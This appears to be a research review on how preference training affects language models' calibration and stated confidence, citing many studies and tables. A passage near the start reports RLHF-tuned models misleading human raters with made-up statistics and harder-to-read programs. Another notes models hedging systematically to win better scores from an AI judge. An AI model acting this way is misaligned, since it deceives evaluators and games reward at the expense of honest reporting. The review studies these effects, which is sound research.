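| Programming, passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

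On the passage questions, people also gave 100% confidence to wrong answers more often after RLHF. But the tuned models became convincing mainly through their content rather than confident phrasing. They invented better evidence and argued more consistently, and their programs were harder to read. In one example, the responses before and after RLHF both begin with "I think", but the later one supports its wrong answer with made-up statistics.

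In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a post on ICLR Blogposts, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute whether this experiment represents ordinary RLHF. They report that the training code cut the passages so short that about 87% of examples no longer contained enough information to find the answer, and that the reward models received none of the passage text. When they supplied the full passages, used a newer model and had it reason step by step, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They re-ran only the version with general preferences and did not repeat the study with people.

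Their critique seriously weakens the evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It also suggests that the risk is greatest when the reward model isn't given the passage, because it can then reward only how convincing an argument sounds. Human raters are in a similar position when they have no time or means to check a claim.

### When hedged answers deserve to lose

Some of the preference for plain answers may be justified. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and answers with weakeners only 32%. A rater who knows nothing about the subject would therefore do better to pick the more confident of two different answers. A reward model trained on her choices might then penalize hedging even when two answers differ only in the hedge, because hedging had been a useful clue.

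Hedged answers can also be less helpful. When Hosking and colleagues told models to be cautious, the share of responses that refused the request rose from 3.5% to 24%. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater who marks this down is objecting to the missing recipe. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main comparison of errors, but smaller differences in helpfulness probably remained.

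Developers sometimes penalize hedging on purpose, because a model can use it to avoid being wrong. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a training method for image-captioning models that sets a limit on uncertain phrases based on the caption's length. Each phrase over the limit cuts the remaining reward by about 10%, so five extra phrases reduce it by 39%. The designers wanted to stop models from hedging systematically to get better scores from an AI judge, while still allowing occasional doubt.

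These reasons justify marking down vague or unnecessary hedges, but not hedges on answers that are likely to be wrong. In another version of Zhou and colleagues' game, Marvin used strengtheners only for right answers and weakeners only for wrong ones, and players learned after each round whether he had been right. They correctly chose whether to rely on him or look up the answer 97% of the time.

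Zhou and colleagues also gave Marvin five misleading phrases in the first 20 rounds. When he hedged right answers, players chose correctly 66% of the time in those rounds, but 98% of the time in later rounds, once his hedges were accurate again. When he was confident about wrong answers, the figures were 76% and 86%. False confidence therefore had the more lasting effect on players' accuracy, although unnecessary hedging lowered it more at first. A rater comparing two responses to a single question can't see these effects, because she doesn't know how often the model is right when it hedges and when it doesn't.

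## What happens to calibration after preference training?

Tuned language models usually give more extreme token probabilities than the pretrained models they came from, and those probabilities match the models' accuracy less well. Their verbalized confidence is also too high, but it can be nearly as high before preference training begins. Much of the evidence comes from comparing models before and after several kinds of training, so it is hard to tell how much of the change comes from preference labels.

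### Early findings, 2022–2023

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, mainly studied pretrained models, but as a quick experiment they also tested one tuned with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its token probabilities looked very miscalibrated. A single temperature adjustment largely fixed this on several unrelated tasks. A temperature $T$ changes the probability of each option $i$ as follows, with the results rescaled to add up to 1:

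$$p_i^{(T)} \propto p_i^{1/T}$$

Temperatures above 1 flatten the probabilities without changing their order. Suppose a pretrained model gives one of two answers a probability of 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, and tuning raises the odds to the power of 2.5. The odds become 15.6 to 1, a probability of 94%. A temperature of 2.5, the value Kadavath and colleagues used, returns the probability to 75%.

This repair is exact only in some cases. As given earlier, the tuned model multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. If rewards rise linearly with the logarithm of the starting probability, tuning raises that probability to a power, which one temperature can undo. If rewards depend on something else, such as a confident tone, no single temperature can undo the change. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause damage that one temperature can't repair.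 Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, later addressed uneven shifts after RLHF by predicting a separate temperature for each token.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that RLHF had also made a much more capable model less well calibrated.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) reported results that looked more encouraging in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They asked five tuned models for an answer and the probability that it was right. Developers often didn't release token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them by sampling ten answers to each question and taking the share that agreed with the most common one. The table gives the ECE of each method on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and science exam questions (SciQ).

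| Model | TriviaQA, sampled | TriviaQA, stated | SciQ, sampled | SciQ, stated | SciQ, stated with four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

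Stated probabilities were better calibrated than sampled ones for every model on the trivia questions. On the science questions (SciQ), they helped much less, and both Claude models were worse calibrated with them. The large improvement on SciQ came from asking for four guesses with a probability for each, much as people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Stated probabilities were also not clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On SciQ, a single stated probability separated them less well than samples did for three of the five models.

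These findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Kadavath and colleagues and OpenAI examined how RLHF affects token probabilities. Tian and colleagues compared two measures of confidence in models already trained with RLHF. A model's stated confidence can be better calibrated than its damaged token probabilities and still be worse calibrated than it would have been without RLHF. Tian and colleagues also found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama 70B's token probabilities.

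Repairing one measure doesn't repair the other. When Zhou and colleagues raised the temperature of tuned models to the maximum, they still used more strengtheners than weakeners. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible reason. It identifies one direction in a model's internal activity that tracks whether an answer is correct and another that tracks verbalized confidence, and the two are almost at right angles.

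### Token probabilities in newer models

The loss of calibration has persisted in more recent open-weight models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared pretrained and tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. It tested the tuned versions both with a plain prompt and with the chat format that marks the user's text and the model's. The last column of the table is for comparison, because a model that was certain of every answer would have an ECE equal to its share of wrong answers.

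| Model | ECE, pretrained | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat format | Share of wrong answers, tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

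Expected calibration error rose by 0.158 on average, and the chat format accounted for only 0.027 of that. The tuned Gemma models assigned close to full confidence to every answer, while the Llama models were roughly halfway to that level.

The calibration of verbalized confidence also got worse. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models to give a percentage for each of the four options separately, average ECE rose from 0.39 in the pretrained models to 0.61 in the tuned ones using the chat format. Only one option in four is right, so a model that always said 100% would have an ECE of 0.75. Their test is harsher than Tian and colleagues' because models had to rate answers they would not have chosen, and the prompt presented each answer as the model's own.

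When the researchers moved the same answer into the user's message, the models' stated percentages fell by 18 points on average, and the confidence they expressed in words fell by 27 points on the same scale. A model that had only learned inflated probabilities would presumably give the same figure no matter who supplied the answer. Some of the overconfidence therefore depends on the model's role in the conversation, which is difficult to explain by coarse labels alone.

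*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the predictions of a pretrained and a tuned Llama 3.1 8B layer by layer to find where in the network calibration changes. When the two versions chose the same answer, their predictions stayed close through the intermediate layers, but the tuned version ended up more confident. Their predictions split sharply at an intermediate layer when they chose different answers. At least on questions where the answers matched, tuning seems to have added confidence without changing how the model reached its answer.

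A single temperature can still remove most of this excess on multiple-choice questions. When Luo and colleagues fitted one using the correct answers, ECE fell from 0.108 to 0.015 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.167 to 0.023 for Qwen2.5 14B, and from 0.238 to 0.052 for Gemma 3 27B.

Outside researchers can make these comparisons only when a developer releases both the pretrained and tuned versions, which rules out the strongest closed models. The results are therefore good evidence about small and medium-sized open models from 2024 and 2025, but weaker evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

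### Which stage of training does the damage?

Researchers need the versions of a model saved between training stages to separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training, and any later reinforcement learning.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. The version tuned with DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the pretrained version and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated. Across more than 650 tests of other models, pretrained models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, and tuned models were often overconfident.

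Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation is that the loss used in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning is a proper scoring rule, whereas a reward for good answers is not. Suppose many questions look alike to a model, and answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for the other 40%. If the model gives A a probability of 70%, its average log loss is 0.696. Lowering that probability to 60% reduces the loss to 0.673. They argue that pretraining is likely to make such easy improvements, provided the model can tell how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing.

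Now suppose the model earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it answers A with probability $q$, its average reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

The reward is highest when $q = 1$. The model would then always answer A and be right 60% of the time, so measuring its confidence by sampling would show it to be 40 points overconfident. A penalty for moving away from the starting model would keep $q$ below 1.

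The training data are equally coarse for log loss and reward maximization, since each question has one answer marked as right. Training with log loss recovers the 60% from those labels, while reward maximization discards it. DPO uses a log loss but applies it to comparisons between responses, so at best the model learns how likely people are to prefer a response. Nakkiran and colleagues say their theory gives no reason to expect calibrated answers from DPO or RLHF, though it doesn't rule them out.

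Supervised fine-tuning can harm calibration. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that it made models overconfident in languages with little training data, even though those languages were absent from the tuning data and the models got no better at them. Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, found that it also pushed Llama 3's probabilities toward 100% when the model labelled the emotions in a text, a task on which people often disagree. The first result fits Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, which predicts calibration only on material similar to the training data.

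### Two accounts of the harm from preference training

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, blame "preference collapse". After preference training, a model favours the chosen response $y_w$ over the rejected one $y_l$ more strongly than people do:

$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x) + \pi(y_l \mid x)} > P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$$

Xiao and colleagues argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is right. This is close to what the coarse-label hypothesis predicts, since treating a 60% preference as a certain win during training would produce this overconfidence. But a small $\beta$ also produces it, even with perfectly accurate labels, and Xiao and colleagues didn't test which was responsible.

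To repair calibration, they fine-tuned four models that had been trained with RLHF or DPO, and whose ECE was between 0.142 and 0.201, on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the correct letters. Although these labels had no gradation, ECE fell to between 0.024 and 0.065. It also fell on a separate set of science questions, and the models did about as well as before on tests of response quality. Label smoothing, which shifts a fixed share of probability from the correct answer to the others, left ECE between 0.101 and 0.190. It softens every label equally, so it gives the model no information about which questions are doubtful.

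These four models were probably worse calibrated originally than is typical, because Xiao and colleagues chose them for their poor calibration. Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B did reasonably well in their tests. More aggressive fine-tuning raised accuracy on familiar kinds of questions much further than the gentler repair did, to between 60% and 85%, but it left ECE higher, even with an added penalty for miscalibration.

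*CATTO* (Parikh, Panchal and colleagues, 2026) gives a different account. DPO's loss depends only on how much more likely the chosen response has become relative to the rejected one, so probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 give the same loss as 0.0002 and 0.0001. Because the loss doesn't fix the absolute probabilities, they can drift up or down. The paper reports models that are overconfident when wrong and underconfident when right.

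The second half of that description needs care, because even a perfectly calibrated model can have less than full confidence in correct answers. If it gives 70% confidence to each of 100 answers, 70 of them will be right. A model is underconfident at that level only if more than 70% of such answers are right.

In their own comparison, they trained Qwen3 4B with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, and found little overall change in calibration. When they tested it on the datasets it had trained on, average ECE was 0.251 before DPO and 0.250 after. When they trained it on MMLU and tested it on five other datasets, average ECE rose from 0.258 to 0.279, with increases on four of them. They built the training data from reasoning text generated by another model, DeepSeek-R1, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of human labels.

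CATTO itself adds a term to the DPO loss that compares the model's confidence $c$ in each token with an estimate $z$ of the chance that the token is correct:

$$z(1-c) + (1-z)c$$

The method reduced ECE by 0.02 to 0.08 compared with ordinary DPO on the datasets used in training, leaving it between 0.151 and 0.260. However, its loss term is not a proper scoring rule. If $z$ is 0.7, the term equals 0.42 at a confidence of 0.7 but 0.30 at a confidence of 1, so minimising it favours full confidence over confidence that matches $z$. The improvement probably depends on other features of the method, such as applying the reverse target to rejected responses.

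### How much does stated confidence rise?

Leng and colleagues provide the most useful figures on how verbalized confidence changes. They first compared models before and after preference training, using two existing pairs, one tuned with DPO and the other with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Each model rated its confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions. The models with only supervised fine-tuning used a fairly broad range of ratings, while the preference-trained models mostly used the top of the scale.

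They then ran PPO themselves on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Some runs used ordinary prompts. In others, they changed a quarter of the single-turn prompts to ask for a confidence rating, so the reward model scored the rating along with the answer. The table shows Llama 3 8B's results when it answered without reasoning first. The average confidence figures are accuracy plus ECE, which is correct if the model was overconfident at every confidence level it used.

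| Test | ECE before PPO | ECE after ordinary PPO | Confidence before PPO | Confidence after ordinary PPO | Confidence after PPO with rating prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.093 | 0.068 | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 93% | 94% | 100% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.461 | 0.425 | 87% | 89% | 99% |
| MMLU, professional subjects | 0.431 | 0.408 | 91% | 91% | 100% |
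| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.861 | 0.884 | 98% | 99% | 100% |

Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary PPO worsens calibration, but for this model ECE fell on four of the six tests. Confidence rose slightly on all six, and accuracy rose by more on those four. For Mistral 7B, ECE rose on five of the six. Both models were already far too confident before preference training, so PPO had little room to raise their average confidence.

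The runs with rating prompts are better evidence that preference training can teach overconfidence. Llama's stated confidence rose almost to the maximum everywhere, and its ratings hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The reward model gave higher scores to high ratings whatever the quality of the answer, and in these runs it could reward those ratings directly. The same prompts had much less effect on Mistral, which was trained with a different reward model. So the result may depend heavily on the particular reward model, and it doesn't show whether that model's bias came from the coarseness of its training labels.

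### Overconfidence without human raters

Right-or-wrong rewards can produce overconfidence even without human preference labels. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) describes training Qwen3 8B on mathematics problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each problem and rewards those a checker marks as correct. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 88% to over 98%, and the standard deviation of its confidence fell from about 8 points to about 3. Its calibration error grew from 0.312 to 0.362, even though the training improved its reasoning.

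*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) traces this to a reward that depends only on correctness. A confident mistake and a hesitant one both get zero reward, so the reward does not train the model to be less confident when it is likely to be wrong.

Replacing the two-valued reward with a finer one makes learning less noisy but doesn't change the incentive. In the example with answers A and B, a grader could give 0.6 for every A and 0.4 for every B. The average reward would still be $0.4 + 0.2q$, so the model would still do best by always answering A. The incentive changes only if the reward depends on the confidence the model expresses, as in the methods that *Beyond Binary Rewards* and later work propose.

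Human preference labels therefore can't be the only cause of overconfidence in tuned models, but they may still contribute to it, particularly in wording. A human rater or a reward model can penalize a model for writing "I think" before its answer, whereas the phrase has no effect on the score from a checker that reads only the final answer.

Reasoning before answering can also affect calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models became underconfident on mathematics problems when they reasoned step by step. The models' most common answer was nearly always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the sampled answers. A newer model's calibration can therefore change because it reasons more, even if its preference training stays the same.

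### A fair test of coarse labels

None of these comparisons varies how finely the preference labels record a judgement. An experiment could test this by collecting each rater's preference once, as a probability, and then producing versions of the dataset that record the same judgements more or less finely.

| Version of the labels | What happens to a 60% preference |
|---|---|
| Graded | Recorded as 0.6 |
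| Two-way, drawn at random | Recorded as a win 60% of the time |
| Majority of five random draws | Recorded as a win 68% of the time |
| Two-way, likelier side | Always recorded as a win |

If coarseness only adds noise, the random two-way labels should produce roughly the same confidence as the graded ones, given enough data. If the harm comes from discarding doubt that raters share, the model trained on the likelier side should be clearly more confident than the others. If raters' dislike of hedging is the main cause, all four models should sound too sure.

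For the comparison to be fair, the researchers would need to hold several other things fixed:

- **The starting model.** *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning is constrained by the confidence levels a model already uses, because it learns from the model's own samples. A model that nearly always says 95% has little chance to discover that 60% would earn more.
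- **The prompts, responses and raters.** The data should include enough pairs that differ mainly in how sure they sound.
- **The loss and the amount of training.** A model that trains for longer on the same pairs can become more extreme whatever the labels.
- **The test questions and their format.** Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results show that confidence can shift by more than 15 points depending on who appears to have given the answer.

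Researchers should report accuracy and average confidence alongside ECE, because ECE can hide a rise in confidence when accuracy also rises, as happened with Llama 3 8B. They should also measure confidence in both token probabilities and wording.

$\beta$ is harder to choose. Holding it fixed would show what happens when a developer changes only the labels. But coarse labels can act much like a smaller $\beta$, so the researchers should also repeat the experiment with $\beta$ adjusted until every tuned model is equally far from the starting model. If the difference in confidence then disappeared, developers could correct for coarse labels by adjusting $\beta$, without collecting new ratings.

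## Do models use too few levels of confidence?

If a model gives 95% confidence for answers that are right 80% of the time, a developer can correct the overconfidence by reading its 95% as 80%. But if the model gives 95% both for answers that are nearly always right and for answers that are often wrong, that correction doesn't help a reader tell them apart. Confidence clustering can therefore lose information that no later adjustment can recover, provided the model could have reported finer distinctions.

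### Three values cover most answers

Dai and Wang measured clustering in six models, using 1,000 questions from MMLU, 1,319 school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and 817 questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). After each answer, the model rated its confidence as a whole number from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty").

| Model | Commonest value | Share of answers with that value | Share with the three commonest values | Distinct values used | Accuracy at the commonest value |
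|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 21 | 85% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 78% | 28 | 79% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 82% | 24 | 76% |
| Qwen3 235B | 95 | 51% | 89% | 19 | 83% |
| Qwen3 30B | 100 | 56% | 90% | 15 | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 92% | 17 | 79% |

Between 89% and 97% of a model's ratings were multiples of five. People also round, but less often. The share was about 74% in Friedman and colleagues' forecasting data.

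Every model's most common confidence value was also too high, by 10 to 29 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's most common value, 100, was hardly informative, because the model got 79% of answers right when it reported 100 and 78% right overall.

This result conflicts with the AUROC of 0.79 that Dai and Wang also report for Gemini 3.1 Pro. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 means that confidence doesn't separate them. If the model gave 100 that often, and was right that rarely when it did, its AUROC could not have been much above 0.6. The study's measures of how informative the ratings were therefore deserve some caution, though the counts of distinct values don't depend on this calculation.

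Clustering also makes ECE less reliable, because moving the edge of one bin can shift a large share of the answers into another bin. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, the same ratings gave an ECE of 0.082 with bins of equal width and 0.051 with bins that held equal numbers of answers.

### Why a 0–20 scale did better

Dai and Wang then varied the scale. Their main measure was metacognitive efficiency, which compares how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones with how well the model does at the task itself. They pick a cutoff, such as 90%, and calculate

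$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

$H$ is the share of right answers with confidence above the cutoff, $F$ the share of wrong answers above it, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones are above the cutoff, meta-$d'$ is about 1. Efficiency is meta-$d'$ divided by $d'$, the matching measure of task performance. An efficiency of 1 means confidence captures all the information available from the task, and 0 means it captures none. Dai and Wang's formula for $d'$ also uses stated confidence, which is unusual, so their ratios are better for comparing scales than for comparing models with people.

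Average efficiency across the six models and an older one, Llama 3 8B, was 0.70 on a 0–5 scale, 0.77 on 0–10, 0.82 on 0–20, 0.77 on 0–50 and 0.76 on 0–100. All seven models did better with 0–20 than with 0–100, though GPT-5.2 improved only from 0.92 to 0.95.

The 0–5 scale probably did badly because these models mostly report high confidence, and it has only two values from 80% to 100%. The 0–100 scale has 21 values in that range, but a model that keeps to multiples of five uses only five of them. The 0–20 scale also has five, but it seems to do better because models spread their ratings more evenly over them, since values such as 17 and 19 aren't multiples of five. In Llama 4 Maverick, the probability of choosing a multiple of five fell from 92% on the 0–100 scale to 67% on the 0–20 scale.

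The models also adapted poorly to unfamiliar ranges. When 60 meant no confidence and 100 meant certainty, their ratings stayed near the top of the range, and efficiency fell for all six models. On a scale from 3 to 38, only seven of the 36 values are multiples of five, but these made up 58% to 68% of each model's ratings. Up to 21% of a model's ratings were well outside the range.

### Do models have a finer scale of words?

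Studies of how models interpret verbal probability expressions suggest that at least the larger ones have a detailed scale of confidence. If so, the confidence they express clusters at a few levels for some other reason.

*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) compared how 94 people and ten models interpreted sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today". Each estimated the probability the speaker had in mind. Seven of the models matched the overall pattern of human answers better than individual people did, and their answers varied less. But the models also confused the speaker's belief with their own. When the sentence contained a checkable claim, the six best models gave the same phrases higher probabilities if the claim was true. The difference was 7 points on average and 49.5 points for "possible".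 People showed a much smaller difference.

*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found less agreement. GPT-4's estimates differed significantly from those of 123 people for 12 of 17 phrases. The medians were 15 points apart for "likely" and 10 points apart for "probable" and "unlikely", but identical for "almost certain".

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people, but generally gave them higher probabilities. "Possible" averaged about 51%, compared with 37% in a 1990 summary of 20 human studies. The models' probabilities were also more symmetrical. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, their probabilities would add up to 100%, and they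 added up to about 96% for the models and 85% for people.

Petridis and colleagues also checked whether each model used words consistently. They gave the model a number, asked for a phrase that described that number, and then asked separately what number the phrase meant. A model that answered 50 every time would be wrong by about 25 points on average.

| Model | Distinct numbers after the round trip | Average error, in points |
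|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 6.6 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 20.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 27.0 |

The counts of distinct numbers understate what a model can express, because the test used only 26 different starting numbers. They also show that more levels aren't always better. GPT-5.4 ended up with nine values and small errors, while Gemma 4 8B had 20 values and used them inconsistently. This fits the earlier calculation that rounding to seven or more well-placed steps makes forecasts only slightly worse. Nine consistent levels would be enough for most purposes. The stronger models can evidently manage that many when they translate a number they have been given, but Dai and Wang's models put most of their own answers on just three levels.

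Researchers need human ratings of realistic hedges, as well as single words, to measure the confidence that a whole sentence conveys. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had four models write answers at five levels of confidence and asked online workers to rate 10,000 of the sentences from 0 to 100, with five workers per sentence. They discarded ratings more than one standard deviation from the average for the intended level, then kept the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings. Of these, 61% were written to express moderate confidence.

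The filter removed careless work, such as a score of 100 for a refusal to answer, but it must also have removed real disagreement. Tao and colleagues accept that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70%. A small model trained on some of the ratings that passed the filter predicted the average scores with a typical error of about 7 points, compared with 14 for GPT-5. Part of that accuracy probably comes from discarding sentences that people interpret differently.

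### Confident wording in five languages

The levels of confidence a model uses also depend on the language it answers in. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 MMLU questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The prompts included example answers, half confident and half uncertain, with phrases supplied by speakers of each language. Crowdworkers who reported advanced proficiency in the relevant language then judged how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded.

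In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions were weakeners. Strengtheners made up 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin, so the model's typical level of confidence isn't fixed. The differences broadly match how speakers of these languages write, which suggests that human text in each language influences the model's confidence, though the example phrases may explain some of the pattern.

For three of the languages, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 speakers of each who were also fluent in English. They played a version of Zhou and colleagues' trivia game with difficult geography questions.

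| Language | GPT-4o's answers with strengtheners that were wrong | How often people relied on strengtheners | Estimated risk of relying on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.3% | 66.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 16.0% | 54.5% | 8.7% |
| German | 15.4% | 61.9% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 14.9% | 78.9% | 11.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two. It is only a rough guide, because the error rates and the reliance rates come from different questions.

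More hedging in Japanese did not protect readers, because participants were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. If weakeners are the default in a language, a reader learns little from seeing one. Similarly, if a model attaches the same phrase to nearly every answer, whether "I think" or "I'm certain", readers can't use it to tell which answers to doubt.

### Is the information missing or lost in speaking?

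A model might state the same confidence in two answers because it has no internal information that distinguishes them, or because it has that information but its stated confidence doesn't reflect it. Most of the evidence supports the second explanation, although the internal information is far from perfect.

The clearest case is Gemma 3 4B, a small model that stated near-maximum confidence on 98% of trivia questions but got only 57% of them right (Cacioli, 2026, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*). Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than chance. A measure based on the probabilities of the answer's first token reached 0.70. Simple classifiers scored between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on which part of the model's internal activity they read. Cacioli trained these classifiers with the correct answers, so their scores show that the activity contains information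 about whether an answer is right, but don't show that the model uses this information when it rates its confidence.

Larger models lose information as well. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probability in 30 models and found an average correlation of only 0.135 for individual questions. The paper describes stated confidence as a lossy channel, which can preserve some of the ranking among answers but shouldn't be read as a probability without checking.

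Stated confidence may also reflect something other than the chance of being right. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* concludes that models form a representation of confidence while they answer and retrieve it when later asked for a rating. This representation explains differences in stated confidence that token probability doesn't, and the paper interprets it as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

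*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) gives reason to doubt that the extra information is about accuracy. In the experiment, a model answered a question and rated its confidence, then saw its answer again and either committed to it or replaced it with "I don't know". Across four models and two sets of questions, ratings on a scale of ten labels predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, by a median of 0.13 in AUROC. The median difference was 0.20 for numerical ratings and only 0.02 for token probability.

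These differences alone could mean that the model estimates its accuracy and abstains when the estimate is too low. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model would commit to an answer, but it predicted correctness only about as well as chance. Stated confidence therefore seems to combine some evidence about the answer with a readiness to commit to it. Since committing is a yes-or-no choice, readiness might need fewer levels than an estimate of accuracy, though the experiment didn't test that.

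The rating format can also hide variation in a model's confidence. One of Kumaran's models, Gemma 4 31B, gave a confidence of 100 on more than 98% of the harder questions, so its numerical ratings were useless for the analysis. When it rated its confidence on the same questions using the ten-step scale of labels, the ratings still varied enough to predict its later choices.

### What narrows the range?

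There are at least four possible causes of clustering, and each calls for a different comparison of base models (pretrained only) with tuned ones.

| Possible cause | Comparison that would test it | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Round numbers in human text | Base and tuned versions with the same scale and the same sample ratings | Base and tuned versions, with sample ratings only for the base models |
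| Wording of the prompt | Base and tuned versions with several scales and instructions | Two formats for base and tuned versions, and many scales for tuned models only |
| Supervised examples | A base model before and after fine-tuning on examples with a wide or narrow spread of confidence | Fine-tuning of small models that developers had already tuned |
| Preference training | One model before and after preference training, with coarse labels and with graded ones | Before and after for a few models, but no comparison of labels |

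Some clustering exists before any tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that the smaller base models often rated their confidence at 8 or 10 out of 10, while larger base models gave more varied ratings. However, the base models' prompt included two worked examples with ratings, so they may have copied some of their values from it.

Dai and Wang suggest that clustering comes from how common certain numbers are in pretraining text, but they tested only tuned models. Their main evidence is that the probabilities of number tokens closely match the ratings the models gave. The two would match whatever caused the clustering, because a model produces its ratings from those probabilities.

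Other evidence suggests that models have no general habit of producing round numbers. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability that models give to each number when a user asks for a random one. Across 15 pairs of base and tuned models, the base models chose multiples of ten about as often as chance would predict, and the tuned models almost never chose them. Any preference for round numbers must therefore be specific to tasks such as rating confidence. Models could still have learned that preference from people's writing, where "90% sure" is much more common than "87% sure".

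Ansari also found that tuning concentrated the choice of number in all 15 pairs. The base version of Gemma 3 4B spread its probability fairly evenly over the numbers from 1 to 30, while the tuned version put practically all of it on 17 when its reply had to begin with "Answer:". So tuning can make a model repeat one number even when raters have no obvious reason to prefer it. But the tuned models had gone through several kinds of training, and Ansari didn't separate their effects.

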